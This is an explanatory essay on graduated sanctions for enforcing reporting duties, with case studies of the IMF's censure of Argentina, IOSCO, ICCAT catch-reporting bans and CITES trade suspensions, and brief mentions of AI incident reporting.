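# Graduated sanctions for withheld safety information: enforcing incident and evaluation reporting without market exclusion

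## Why exclusion is a weak threat and what a ladder adds

Graduated sanctions are penalties that an authority applies in stages, moving to a heavier one when a lighter one has failed. They matter most where the heaviest penalty is exclusion. Many international organisations, licensing agencies and market regulators run *access regimes*, in which they admit a state or company on conditions and can exclude it if it breaks them. These conditions often include an *information duty*, an obligation to supply specified data, reports or access for testing. Fishing vessels have to declare their catches, and the European Union and some American states now require frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) to report serious safety incidents and disclose some information about how they test their models.

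*Exclusion* means expulsion from a membership body, or complete loss of the right to sell in a market. An *intermediate sanction* is anything heavier than a warning and lighter than exclusion, such as a fine or a suspension of voting rights. An *enforcement ladder* is a series of sanctions ordered by severity, with rules for moving up and down between them. Each sanction is a rung.

Institutions can use access to induce compliance because people want it. Gustafsson (2017), in *Compliance and Membership Value in International Economic Law*, argues that states and firms join international arrangements for the benefits of belonging, which include reputation and a say in decisions as well as the arrangement's intended benefits. On their own, these benefits induce compliance only up to the point where the marginal benefit equals the marginal cost of complying. An institution can induce more compliance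 if it can withhold the benefits from those who fall short, and it has few other tools where force is not an option.

An authority that can only warn or expel will usually warn, because expulsion hurts people who did nothing wrong. Customers lose a product, and the expelled member's allies have to choose sides. *Membership sanctions* (Buscemi, 2025) lists what international organisations can do to a defiant member: expel it, suspend some or all of its rights, or cut off some of the services they provide. They use these powers cautiously, because sanctions can polarise and undermine the whole membership, and they usually wait until a member has blatantly placed itself outside the institutional order. A member that quietly fails to submit its figures has not gone that far. Expulsion also ends the member's duty to report, which makes the gap in the authority's knowledge permanent.

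Domestic regulators have the same problem. Most later writing on graduated enforcement builds on Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which observes that many agencies' only effective power is to withdraw or suspend a licence. Taking a television station off the air, for example, is so drastic that an agency can do it only for the most extraordinary offences. The threat is therefore weak, and a very strict law can lead to too little regulation. The book describes the same effect in criminal justice, where juries who think the death penalty is too harsh for rape will not convict, and many police officers decline to arrest drunk drivers who would face mandatory prison.

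*The Benign Big Gun*, a chapter on enforcement, illustrates the problem with a simplified example. Suppose a law covers five offences of rising seriousness but provides only two punishments, which the public considers right for the third and fourth. The two lightest offences go unpunished because either punishment would be too harsh. For the worst offence, both are too mild, and a bold enough firm may profit from committing it whichever one the authority imposes. Adding milder and harsher punishments closes both gaps.

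### Late, missing and false reports

A party can break an information duty by *late filing*, *non-filing*, or *false filing* (submitting information that is wrong or misleadingly incomplete).

Late filing, non-filing and false filing differ greatly in how easily an authority can detect them. An authority can identify a late report from its filing date. Non-filing is just as easy to detect when reports are due on fixed dates, as with an annual return, but much harder when an event triggers the duty to report, because a company that has hidden an incident and one that has had none both file nothing. A false report may contain no sign that it is false, so someone has to check it against another source.

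Information duties are unusual because the party under the duty holds the evidence of the breach. An inspector who suspects a factory of polluting a river can take samples downstream, but one who suspects a company of withholding a bad test result has to learn of it from the company or somebody inside it.

*Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) opens with the enforcement of fishing quotas in England. Inspectors could reach only a very small proportion of vessels and landings, so the quota system relied heavily on skippers' reports of their own catches, and under-reporting was extensive. The National Audit Office, which audits British public spending, judged the number of undetected infringements impossible to determine. That left the department in charge almost unable to measure whether its enforcement was working.

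### When concealment pays

A short inequality shows what a sanction has to do. Let G be the gain from concealing something and p the chance that the concealment comes to light. Let q be the chance that the authority then applies the sanction, and S the cost of the sanction to the offender. For a party that weighs only costs and gains, the threat deters concealment when

p × q × S > G

Suppose, with invented numbers, that concealment is worth 5 to a company and the chance of discovery is 0.3. Exclusion would cost the company 1,000, but the authority would impose it in only one discovered case in a hundred, so q is 0.01. The expected cost is 0.3 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 3, which is less than 5, so the company conceals. If the authority instead imposes a fine of 40 in four discovered cases out of five, the expected cost is 0.3 × 0.8 × 40 = 9.6, which is more than 5, so the company files. The fine is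 one twenty-fifth the size of the loss from exclusion, but it deters better because the authority is much more likely to impose it.

Making exclusion harsher can weaken the threat in the first case, because q tends to fall as S rises. A sanction that hurts the offender more usually also does more harm to everyone who depends on the offender, so the authority is less willing to apply it. If S doubles to 2,000 and q falls to 0.004, the expected cost drops to 2.4. If the authority instead keeps exclusion in reserve above the fine, the two expected costs add up to 12.6, and the authority loses nothing by having both.

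Real firms do not know p and q. Ayres and Braithwaite note that when a firm faces many possible sanctions, each with its own odds, working out those odds is expensive even with the best legal advice, and that this gives the regulator room to bluff. They draw on Keith Hawkins's 1984 study of British water pollution inspectors, who could threaten only trivial fines. The inspectors talked instead about the humiliation of a court appearance, and presented enforcement as a process that would continue until the polluter complied. The threat depends on the q that the firm believes in, at least until a litigious firm tests it.

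S need not be money either. When Brent Fisse and Braithwaite interviewed executives of large corporations that had been through publicity crises, they found that financial damage was not widespread. The executives still cared deeply, and valued their own and their company's reputation for its own sake. Publishing the fact that a company has failed to report may therefore be a real sanction, and it does not harm customers.

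The chance of discovery, p, also depends partly on how the authority behaves. In Braithwaite's fieldwork with nursing home and coal mine inspectors, those who acted like tough law enforcers got little information, while friendly ones got tip-offs. Mine safety directors would take an inspector aside, describe a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix, and point to the files that documented it. Part of the directors' motive was fear of punishment, so an agency that never punished would lose these tip-offs too. For a duty to report information, the authority's behavior matters more than the size of the fine, because p is the hardest of the quantities to raise by other means.

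### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite designed their ladder around these observations. They draw it as a pyramid because most of the activity should take place at the bottom. In their example, the regulator begins with persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then prosecutes, then temporarily shuts the plant or suspends the licence, and finally revokes the licence permanently. They wanted other industries to adopt the form of escalating sanctions but not necessarily this list, which they say would not suit banking.

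The rule for moving between the rungs is tit for tat. The regulator cooperates while the firm cooperates, gets tougher when the firm cheats, and eases off as soon as the firm complies again. John Scholz had already derived this rule from game theory by treating regulation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by exploiting the other once but both do better over time if they cooperate. Braithwaite reached the same rule from his finding that many managers comply because it is the law, or because they think it right, and that treating them as crooks destroys their good will. A regulator rarely knows whether it faces such a manager, and the same manager may change from month to month, so it is reasonable to start gently with all of them and escalate when one refuses to cooperate.

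Persuasion at the bottom of the ladder still needs a credible threat behind it. Chester Bowles, who worked in American price control during the Second World War, estimated that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule unconditionally and 5 percent would try to evade it. The other 75 percent would probably comply too, but only if the threat against the dishonest 5 percent was credible. This is why the ladder has a severe sanction at the top, and why Ayres and Braithwaite insist that the regulator give firms plenty of warning and enough time to comply before each step up. Escalation also removes a firm's incentive to stall by negotiating for years, because the penalty grows while the breach lasts.

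The evidence for the pyramid in the 1992 book is thinner than its influence would suggest. A survey of 96 Australian agencies found a cluster that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. The central bank, for example, could take over other banks but in practice got its way by quiet pressure. The book takes this as a hint that a tall pyramid pushes enforcement down to its base, but concedes that the survey could not measure whether those agencies achieved their goals any better than the rest.

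Critics have mostly asked what happens when the conditions for escalation are missing. One such condition is repeated contact. Ayres and Braithwaite admit that persuasion fails with a profit-seeking offender whom the regulator will meet only once, such as someone caught at customs in a foreign country. This is less of a worry for access regimes than for most regulation, because a member has to file again next year and a company with a product on the market generally wants to sell the next one.

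The need for a credible top sanction is harder to meet. An agency with severe powers it has never used may lose in court, or give in to political pressure, the first time it tries to use them. Doubts about an agency's resolve can also arise, as they did with ASIC, Australia's financial regulator. The Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG) quotes Professor Sparrow, who had worked with ASIC, on the concern that it had not been prepared to take serious criminal action when this might well have been warranted. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that an agency can sustain its reputation for a long time with one well-chosen case, in which it has political backing and decisively defeats a powerful company. That is fair, but it assumes that such a case arises and that the agency wins it.

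Later writers looked outside the agency for enforcement power. Braithwaite proposed "networked escalation" for poor countries that cannot by themselves overcome resistance from large corporations, with other organisations adding to the pressure at each step. Gunningham and Sinclair's *Smart Regulation* (2017) adds two more sides to the pyramid, so that companies themselves and outside parties can act as surrogate regulators when the state is weak. This strengthens enforcement if those parties have leverage of their own, but it also makes the authority depend on people whose interests it does not control.

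Baldwin and Black raise other objections. Where the risk is catastrophic, an authority may have to go straight to the upper rungs, because the harm could occur while it is still trying the lower ones. Coming back down is also hard, since a prosecution damages the relationship on which persuasion depends. Some firms respond far more to competitors or to the culture of their industry than to any regulator, so working up from the bottom wastes time. Baldwin and Black also object that the theory deals more with responding to breaches than with detecting them. For information duties, this last objection is arguably the most important, because a ladder can raise q but does nothing about a breach that nobody has noticed.

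[Correction to the last sentence above, which should read: "For information duties this last complaint weighs most, since a ladder can raise q but does nothing about a breach that nobody has noticed."]

### Breaches that nobody planned

All of this assumes that the party in breach has something to hide, but Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that states seldom break treaties on purpose. More often the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the staff and money to do what it promised, or the change takes longer than the treaty allows. They consider sanctions costly, hard to mobilise and of doubtful effect, and think it better to clarify the rules and help states that fall short. Scholars call this the managerial view of compliance.

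Their best evidence comes from reporting under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Four years after governments signed it, only about half of the member states had fully reported their annual consumption of chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals it restricts. Most of the others, a group of experts found, were developing countries that could not collect the data without technical help, so fining them would not have produced it.

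Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that nobody can verify how well states comply in general, and they offer the propensity to comply as a working assumption. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) criticize the conclusions others have drawn from it. They argue that governments mostly choose to sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway, so high compliance with these treaties shows nothing about compliance with more demanding ones. Similarly, a school orchestra may make few mistakes only because it picked easier music.

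Their model illustrates the point with two countries that would each charge a 100 percent tariff without a treaty. If one cheats, the other raises tariffs for a number of periods as punishment. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if the threatened punishment lasts only two periods. Deeper cuts need longer punishment, and even a threat to punish forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. The figures depend on the assumptions, but reporting duties also need stronger penalties when they require more of a company. A company will hand over what it would have published anyway, whatever the sanction, so a high filing rate for routine reports gives little assurance that it will also report a damaging test result.

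The managerial school's answer to deliberate cheating is transparency. Downs and colleagues quote Chayes and Chayes as holding that a high chance of discovery deters by itself, because a party that expects exposure expects to lose the benefit of cheating. In the inequality, if discovery wipes out the gain, concealment is worth only (1 − p) × G. That is 3.5 in the invented example, still slightly more than the expected loss of 3 from rarely used exclusion. If p rises to 0.4, the gain falls to 3 and the expected loss from exclusion rises to 4, so better detection can make even a weak sanction deter concealment.

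One of Chayes and Chayes's own cases falls between the two camps, because neither talk alone nor exclusion settled it. The Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, although its 1972 missile defence treaty with the United States allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of the country. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space. The United States never seriously pursued withdrawal from the treaty, but it tied progress on future arms agreements to the dispute. After some years, the Soviet Union admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

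When a report is missing, an authority seldom knows at first whether the party was unable to file it or is hiding something. The lower rungs of the ladder help it find out. A *cure period*, meaning time to fix a breach before the next sanction applies, lets a party that misread the rule or lacked the staff catch up, especially if the authority offers help. If the party still sends nothing, the authority has a reason to escalate. A cure period is riskier when a report is false, because a party that lied on purpose can use the time to improve its story.

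## Withdrawing standing: the IMF, Argentina and IOSCO

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments that run short of foreign currency and reviews the economies of all its members. It depends on members' own statistics for both jobs. If a member withholds them, the IMF can take away its standing: its good name, its right to borrow, its vote and finally its membership. The sanctions do not include fines.

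### The duty and the ladder behind it

Article VIII, Section 5 of the IMF's founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement, lets the Fund require members to provide any information it considers necessary for its work. The minimum they must report includes gold and foreign exchange holdings, trade, national income and price indices. Members promise figures as detailed and accurate as practicable. The Fund must allow for differences in what members can supply, and it cannot demand detail that would expose the affairs of individuals or companies.

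The IMF's Executive Board, which runs the Fund on the members' behalf, set the enforcement rules in a January 2004 decision, *Strengthening the Effectiveness of Article VIII, Section 5*. The decision treats supplying inaccurate information as a failure to provide information, so non-filing and false filing lead to the same sanctions. The first steps differ slightly. If data are missing, the Managing Director, who heads the Fund, asks for them. If data look wrong, the Managing Director must consult the member about whether it lacks the capacity to do better. In both cases, the member then gets at least a month's notice before the matter goes to the Board.

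A member that cannot produce the data, or cannot make them more accurate, is not in breach. It only has to send provisional figures to the best of its ability, and the Board can ask it to improve its statistics, with technical help from the Fund if the member wants it. This rule writes the managerial view of compliance into law. Governments could abuse the exception, since any of them can claim that its statistics office is weak, and the Fund has to give the member the benefit of any doubt. But once the Managing Director has given notice, the member has to demonstrate that it was unable to comply.

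If the Board does find a breach, five sanctions follow in a fixed order.

| Rung | What it involves | When it becomes available |
|---|---|---|
| Remedial actions with deadlines | The Board tells the member what to repair and by when, normally within 90 days for data that are still missing | Once the Board finds a breach |
| Declaration of censure | The Board publicly names the breach and the actions that the member has not taken, and may set a new deadline | Once a deadline for remedial actions passes |
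| Ineligibility | The member can no longer use the Fund's general resources, the main pool from which it lends | Once a deadline set in the censure passes |
| Suspension of voting rights | The member's votes no longer count and its governor loses office; needs 70 percent of total voting power | Six months after ineligibility |
| Compulsory withdrawal | The member has to leave the Fund; needs a majority of governors with 85 percent of total voting power | Six months after suspension |

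Before it censures a member, the Board may also issue a statement of concern, which gives the member one more period to respond. The Fund publishes all these decisions except findings of trivial breaches.

The IMF built its ladder of sanctions over decades. The IMF's *The Third Amendment* shows that suspension of voting rights entered the Articles only in November 1992. Until then, the IMF had no sanction between ineligibility and compulsory withdrawal. A 2003 IMF staff paper, written to prepare for the new decision, proposed relying more on flexible remedies short of ineligibility, which led to the lower steps of the ladder.

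Almost every step up is optional. According to a revised IMF proposal of January 2004, a number of Directors wanted to oblige the Managing Director to recommend the next sanction once its conditions were met when the Board discussed the draft. The text the Board adopted still uses "may" at each of these points. That leaves room for leniency and diplomacy, but a member can also miss a deadline and reasonably hope that nothing will happen. The IMF's *Review of Data Provision to the Fund for Surveillance Purposes* (2024) kept the same sanctions in the same order but extended the list of required data from 12 items to 27, some of them only for members with systemically important financial sectors.

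### Argentina's inflation figures

Argentina's government took control of the national statistics institute, INDEC, in 2007. People inside and outside the country questioned INDEC's inflation figures from then on, according to IPS's *Argentina Pins Hopes on Bumper Grain Harvest* (2013), a news agency report. INDEC put 2012 inflation at 10.8 percent, while the private sector and the parliamentary opposition estimated it at 25.6 percent.

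VCPost's *IMF says Argentina meets targets for more accurate data* (2014) reports that analysts accused the government of under-reporting inflation for political gain and to reduce what it paid on inflation-indexed debt. The gain from concealment, G in the previous section's inequality, therefore included savings on debt payments every year.

Fund staff could not question the Argentine government about INDEC's figures in the usual way, because Argentina had not completed an Article IV consultation, the Fund's regular review of a member's economy, since July 2006. They relied on public sources instead. Their January 2013 briefing, published three years later as the IMF's *Argentina* (2016), compares the official inflation figures with other estimates. Official inflation averaged 8.8 percent a year in 2007–11, while private analysts put it above 21 percent and provincial statistics offices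 put it at about 17 percent.

In the briefing, staff also checked INDEC's inflation figures against wages. Excluding 2009, nominal wages rose by roughly 23 percent a year. If INDEC's inflation figures were right, real wages grew by 13 percent a year, which staff did not find plausible. Using private inflation estimates, real wages grew by about 2 percent a year. Official figures also showed the economy growing by an average of 6.9 percent a year over the same period, compared with 4.3 percent in a small sample of private estimates. Staff warned that these private growth estimates probably had flaws of their own and were useful only as a guide to the likely scale of the error.

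The chance of discovery, p, was close to 1, because anyone can collect prices in shops and the provinces were already doing so. This makes Argentina an unusually clear case of false filing, since the Fund's difficulty was deciding how to respond to a breach that was public knowledge.

The IMF was slow to act formally. Staff date the inaccurate data from early 2007, but the Board did not find Argentina in breach until 13 July 2011. On 1 February 2012, the IMF (2012) regretted the lack of progress on the price index and noted that the authorities intended to take some remedial measures. That September, the IMF (2012) again found too little progress and issued the statement of concern. On 1 February 2013, the IMF (2013) issued a declaration of censure and gave Argentina until 29 September to bring its inflation and growth figures into line with international guidelines.

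MercoPress' *IMF again warns Argentina new inflation index is not enough* (2013) calls the censure an unprecedented move against a member. The economy minister, Hernán Lorenzino, complained that the Fund sanctions countries that do not follow its prescriptions. MercoPress' *Argentina lashes back at the IMF but announces new CPI* (2013) reports that he also announced a national consumer price index, which would that year replace an index covering only Greater Buenos Aires. In April a Fund official, Miguel Savastano, told journalists that a new index would not by itself end the censure.

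### The missed deadline and the action lists

Argentina missed the September deadline. Under the 2004 decision, the Managing Director, Christine Lagarde, could then have asked the Board to declare the country ineligible for Fund resources. She had earlier warned Argentina of a "red card". But on 9 December the IMF (2013) set another timetable. It noted that Argentina had not adopted the measures but acknowledged its work on a new index. LatinNews' *Argentina* (2013) interpreted this as a softer line.

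The new, more specific timetable required Argentina to complete a first set of actions by the end of March 2014, including publishing the national price index and revised growth estimates. Further sets were due by the end of September 2014 and the end of February 2015. After each deadline, the Managing Director had 45 days to report to the Board, which would then review the case again.

This produced results for a year. Argentina introduced a new index in January 2014 with technical advice from the Fund, and a revised series showed that the economy had grown by 3 percent in 2013, not 5 percent, as MercoPress (2014) reports. In June the Board recognised that Argentina had implemented all of the first set of actions, according to a statement reproduced in MercoPress' *IMF welcomes Argentina's implementation of actions on CPI and GDP indexes* (2014). On 15 December the IMF (2014) recognised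 that Argentina had also implemented all of the second set.

On 3 June 2015 the IMF (2015) found that Argentina had not completed some of the third set of actions, due in February, and was still not fully meeting its obligation to supply accurate data. The Board again chose not to escalate, and instead extended the process by a year and added more actions.

Mauricio Macri took office as president in December 2015 after making the repair of INDEC a key election promise (Public Finance Focus, *Argentina’s improved inflation data passes IMF test*). By 31 August 2016 the IMF (2016) judged a revised growth series to be broadly in line with international standards, but it wanted more time to see how another new price index performed. On 9 November the IMF (2016) lifted the censure and the statement of concern, and concluded its first Article IV consultation with Argentina in more than ten years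 (IMF, 2016).

### Whether censure worked

The censure lasted three years and nine months. The government that had provoked it was in office for the first 34 months, and Argentina met its obligation eleven months after that government left. Judging by these dates alone, an election brought Argentina into compliance after the Fund had failed to.

The next sanction, declaring Argentina ineligible to borrow from the Fund, was also a weak threat because Argentina was not borrowing from it. The staff briefing describes a government that covered its deficits mostly at home, with money from the central bank, the pension system and a state bank. Part of the remaining finance came from not paying the holders of bonds on which it had already defaulted. Ineligibility might have embarrassed Argentina further or worried investors, but its access to foreign capital markets depended far more on its dispute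 with those bondholders. It returned to the markets in 2016 after settling with them.

Obliging the Managing Director to escalate would not have fixed this weakness. Raising q, the chance that the authority applies a sanction, does not help much when S, the harm the sanction does to the offender, is close to zero. Suspending Argentina's voting rights would probably have hurt it more, since it cared enough about its voice in international finance to quarrel with the Fund in public. But the Board could do that only after imposing ineligibility and waiting a further six months, and then only with 70 percent of the votes. The drafters had ordered the sanctions by how severe they are for a member that needs loans. For a member that does not, the third rung is arguably lighter than the second. The same problem can arise with companies, since a bar on government contracts means little to a firm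 that sells only to consumers.

The Fund's restraint in 2013 and 2015 therefore seems less timid than it first appears. Declaring Argentina ineligible in December 2013 would have used up a sanction that carried little weight, and might have ended the technical cooperation that was just beginning. But the restraint hurt the Fund's credibility, because other members could see that a country might miss a deadline attached to a censure and be given a new one.

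Even so, the dated lists plausibly did some good. While the first list was in force, the old government published a lower growth figure than the one it had already announced, which was awkward for it. A general demand for accurate statistics would have let Argentina claim success as soon as it launched an index under a new name. The lists made that harder because they set out which steps were due and when, and the Board could accept some steps while holding out for others. For example, it could approve the growth figures in August 2016 and wait until November for the price index.

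When the new government took office, both sides already knew what was unfinished. It is unclear how much time that saved, but eleven months is quick for rebuilding an institution that had lost its credibility over nine years.

However, Argentina completed every item on the first two lists and still did not have accurate statistics. Many private economists still doubted the figures in December 2014, when the Board recognised that Argentina had fully implemented the second list. In 2016 the Fund welcomed a new price index because it was meant to address the inaccuracies of the previous one. An authority can use a list of actions to check whether a member has done certain things, but a government that wants the sanction lifted has every reason to do those things and no more. The more important test was whether the resulting numbers agreed with independent ones. The Board seems to have understood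 this by the end, when it withheld approval of the last index until it had seen more data.

It is also hard to say how much of the progress in 2014 came from the censure. Lorenzino announced the national index within a day or so of it, which suggests that the censure prompted the announcement. But the authorities had told the Fund a year earlier that they intended to take some remedial measures. With only one country, and no similar country that the Fund did not censure, nobody can separate the effect of the censure from what the authorities already planned to do.

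Censure may also have worked through domestic politics. When the new government wanted to resume normal relations, it asked the Fund to publish its staff briefings on Argentina from 2013–15. The IMF's *Amendment to Steps to Address Excessive Delays* (2016) explains that the authorities expected publication to help build agreement at home on a new consultation. They evidently thought that an outside judgement carried weight with Argentines. None of the evidence here shows whether the censure itself won Macri any votes.

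Those briefings came from a second, smaller ladder that the Fund set up in February 2012 for members who put off their consultations. The Managing Director sends a letter once a consultation is a year overdue and repeats it annually. After 18 months, the member's name goes on a public list, and staff brief the Board using whatever information they can find. The Fund decided to keep the briefings confidential, partly because they might contain serious mistakes and partly because publication could reduce the pressure on a member to resume consultations. The arrangement is useful because the Fund can still assess a withholding member while the dispute goes on, though the member has no chance to put its side to the staff who write the assessment.

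### Securities regulators and the memorandum

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the association of stock and bond market regulators, used some of the same sanctions to enforce a different kind of duty to provide information. Regulators often need records from abroad, for example when suspected insider trades went through a foreign broker whose customers they cannot identify. In 2002 IOSCO adopted a multilateral memorandum of understanding whose signatories agree to obtain such information for one another, including bank and brokerage records and the names of the people behind an account.

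Before a regulator can sign, IOSCO checks whether national law allows the regulator to collect the records and pass them on. Some members failed that check because of secrecy laws that only their parliaments could change. For years IOSCO relied on encouragement, target dates and technical help. In 2013 it began applying graduated measures to members that had still not signed. It listed them publicly, barred them from leadership posts and limited their votes, but let them remain members.

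The memorandum had roughly a hundred signatories when the measures began in 2013 and more than 120 by 2020, out of a membership not much larger than that. This looks better than the Fund's record with Argentina, but the number was already rising before 2013 and the help with drafting laws continued alongside the sanctions, so the sanctions may not explain all of the increase. However, the members that had not signed by 2013 were the ones whose laws were hardest to change, which makes the later increase somewhat more impressive than it looks.

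IOSCO had one advantage over the Fund because its sanctions took posts and votes from the regulators themselves, who value their position among colleagues abroad. But the regulators usually could not cure the breach. Legislators could, and few of them care who chairs an IOSCO committee. Public listing gave a regulator something to show its finance ministry when it asked for a new law, so the sanction may have helped the agency it targeted. However, a signature establishes only that a regulator has the power to share records, so the number of signatories does not measure how promptly and fully regulators answer requests.

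## Withdrawing part of market access: tuna catches and wildlife trade

The IMF and IOSCO can take away votes, posts, loans and reputation, but this had little effect on Argentina while it was not borrowing. Organisations that control a resource or a market can threaten a more tangible loss. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT), through which governments set catch limits for tuna and similar fish, bars countries from keeping any species whose catch they do not report. Under CITES, the treaty on international trade in endangered wildlife, a country that stops reporting can lose its trade in every listed species.

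### No data, no fish

ICCAT's scientists need to know how many fish each country catches to estimate how many are left. Each party's annual catch totals by species, known as Task I data, are due by July of the following year, but many parties did not send them. In 2010 ICCAT adopted a new penalty for shortfin mako sharks. From 2013, parties that had not reported their mako catches could not keep any makos. A year later ICCAT (2011) adopted a similar penalty for other species in Recommendation 11-15, noting that non-reporting remained a problem despite many earlier measures.

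Under the recommendation, a party that does not fully report its catch of a species for a given year may not keep that species on board from the following year until it submits the missing data. Its crews must put back any they catch, but they can still fish for all other species.

Parties also have to report zero catches, because a blank could otherwise mean either that a country caught no blue marlin or that nobody had filled in the form. ICCAT's form now includes a grid with a row for each stock and a column for each type of fishing gear. The party enters 1 where it caught something, including fish it threw back, and 0 where it caught nothing. Leaving a cell blank is now a clear breach, and a party can hide a catch only by entering a false number.

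ICCAT (2015) set out the yearly cycle in guidelines that it had tried out in 2013 and 2014. For fish caught in 2022, it runs as follows:

1. By July 2023, each party sends its catch data to the secretariat, ICCAT's permanent staff.
2. The secretariat consults ICCAT's scientific committee, marks each party's data for each stock as complete, incomplete or missing, and circulates the results.
3. At the annual meeting in November 2023, the compliance committee reviews the results along with anything the parties have to say about them. It names those with gaps and considers whether to recommend further action under ICCAT's other rules.
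4. The committee notifies each of these parties that it may not retain the species concerned from 2024.
5. Once a party sends the missing data, the secretariat checks them, consulting the chairs of the committee and the commission where necessary. If the data look complete, it promptly tells the party that it can keep the species again.
6. At the next annual meeting, the committee reviews that decision and can reimpose the ban if it finds that data are still missing.

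The months between July and the start of the ban work as a cure period, though the guidelines do not use that term. Recommendation 11-15 says parties with missing data "shall" lose the right to retain the species, whereas the IMF's rules use "may" at almost every step. The committee therefore has to decide whether data are missing, but not whether the gap deserves a penalty.

The principle behind the ban is to restrict only the access that the missing data concern. The sanction is therefore proportional to what is withheld, and a country that hides a larger, more valuable catch loses more. The ban also limits the damage from missing data, because fleets should not be landing fish from a stock that scientists cannot assess. A regulator could apply the same principle to a single capability of an AI model.

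The ban is much weaker for species that crews catch by accident and earn little from, such as some sharks. A fleet loses almost no income when it can't keep them, and a shark that has spent hours on a hook may be dead by the time the crew releases it.

The Indian Ocean Tuna Commission (IOTC) has a similar but softer rule. Under its *Resolution 18/07 on Measures Applicable in Case of Non-Fulfilment of Reporting Obligations* (2018), the commission "may consider" a ban after hearing the party's explanation, and gives priority to repeated failures. It exempts countries that cannot report because of civil conflict and works with them on other ways to collect the data. Funding is also available to help developing countries improve their statistics. This approach is closer to the managerial view of compliance and fairer to a government that cannot count its catch. But a party that chooses not to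 report has less to fear, because a ban is not automatic. IOTC (2022), in a guide to the same resolution, still described patchy data as an obstacle to assessing fish stocks.

### Whether reporting improved

Reporting to ICCAT seems to have improved after the rule took effect. According to ICCAT, parties at a 2016 meeting said that better reporting had made it easier for the compliance committee to finish its work. American officials also noted "demonstrated improvement" in the reporting of catches and other information, in a statement carried by the news site Saving Seafood. These are the impressions of people who took part in the reviews, and they do not separate the ban's effect from that of ICCAT's other measures at the time, such as its annual review of every party's record. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much the ban contributed.

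Spencer, Maguire and Molenaar (2016) were less satisfied in *Report of the Second Independent Performance Review*, which covered ICCAT's work since 2008. They praised ICCAT's forms and protocols for collecting data but concluded that it still needed to make much more data available. They also thought the annual compliance reviews should focus more on whether parties obey the fishing rules and less on whether they submit their data. That is a reasonable complaint about how the committee uses its time, but it is hard to judge whether a party has kept to its catch limit without knowing its catch.

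Gaps persisted after that review. Algeria's reply to ICCAT shows that it received a compliance letter after the 2019 meeting about missing Task I information for some species. ICCAT's summary of its 2025 compliance letters lists reporting problems for Albania, Algeria and Angola, among others (ICCAT, 2025). The summary has codes for reporting problems, overfishing and requests for an action plan, but none for a retention ban, so it doesn't show how often ICCAT applied that sanction. If the committee overlooks cases where the ban is mandatory, the ban is discretionary in practice.

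### Suspending a country's wildlife trade

CITES requires each member country to report its trade in listed species by 31 October of the following year. CITES's *Annual Reports* (2002), a paper for a conference of the members, calls these reports the "only available means" of monitoring the volume of this trade. A country can ask for more time by writing to CITES with good reasons before the deadline.

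If a country files nothing for three years in a row without adequate justification, it comes before the Standing Committee, the member states that oversee the treaty between conferences. The committee gives it 60 days to send the missing reports. If it doesn't, the secretariat publishes a recommendation that no member authorise trade with the country in any listed species until the reports arrive, though some suspensions cover only commercial trade. The Associated Press (2012) reported that seven countries facing suspension, some for missing reports and others for weak wildlife laws, stood to lose millions of dollars in commerce. About 97 percent of the species that CITES covers are commercially traded, for uses including food, fuel and forest products.

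The threat often works quickly. In November 2017 the committee warned five countries, and two filed in time, according to CITES's *Submission of Annual Reports* (2018). In November 2023 it warned eleven, and eight filed in time, according to CITES's *Submission of Annual Reports* (2025). The other six cases, three from each round, ended in suspension.

| Country | Trade suspended | Suspension lifted |
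|---|---|---|
| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | 30 January 2018 | 8 February 2018 |
| Dominica | 30 January 2018 | 17 May 2018 |
| Djibouti | 30 January 2018 | Still in force in early 2025 |
| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | 12 January 2024 | The same day |
| Brunei | 12 January 2024 | 27 February 2024 |
| Somalia | 12 January 2024 | Still in force in early 2025 |

In 14 of the 16 cases, reports that had been missing for years arrived within about six months of the warning. The secretariat also sent reminders during the 60 days, and some governments may have needed only a reminder. Even so, the timing is better evidence of an effect than any available for the tuna ban.

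The threat has been less successful at getting countries to report every year. Brunei, Equatorial Guinea and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines were on both lists, six years apart. Equatorial Guinea responded to the 2017 warning by filing its reports for 2014, 2015 and 2016. Governments may learn from this that only the third missed deadline has consequences.

The overall numbers do not show a lasting improvement either. IISD, a research institute that follows environmental negotiations, reported that 14 countries faced suspension in January 2016. The number was 5 in November 2017 and 11 in November 2023, and by early 2025 another 7 had fallen three years behind. The secretariat announced in 2018 that, for the first time, no country had missed three consecutive reports, but its count included the 2017 reports, which were not yet due, and 13 countries had already missed those for 2015 and 2016.

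### São Tomé and Príncipe

São Tomé and Príncipe, an island state off central Africa, has been through the procedure twice. In January 2016 the committee found that it had filed no annual reports for three years and gave it until 15 March. It missed the deadline, and the secretariat announced the suspension on 16 March in CITES's *Recommendation to suspend trade for non-submission of annual reports* (2016). By October 2018 the country was no longer on the list of suspended members.

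In March 2022 the committee found that it had again missed three years of reports, and on 13 May CITES (2022) announced a new suspension. The secretariat lifted it almost three years later, on 25 March 2025, after the missing reports had arrived (CITES, *Withdrawal of recommendation to suspend trade for non-submission of annual reports*, 2025).

Another sanction may have contributed to the delay. On 17 May 2022, four days after the second suspension began, CITES recommended that members also stop all commercial trade in listed species with São Tomé because it had made too little progress on its wildlife law. After that, filing the missing reports would have reopened only non-commercial trade, so the government had little reason to hurry. Commercial trade stayed closed when the reports came in. The small administration may instead have lacked the staff to write them, but when two sanctions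 cover the same trade, correcting one breach brings less reward.

Overlapping sanctions can also confuse traders. In early 2005 the United States lifted its ban on wildlife from Liberia after CITES ended a suspension over missing reports. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service then had to reimpose the ban after the CITES secretariat pointed out that Liberia was still suspended over its legislation.

### Narrow and broad suspensions

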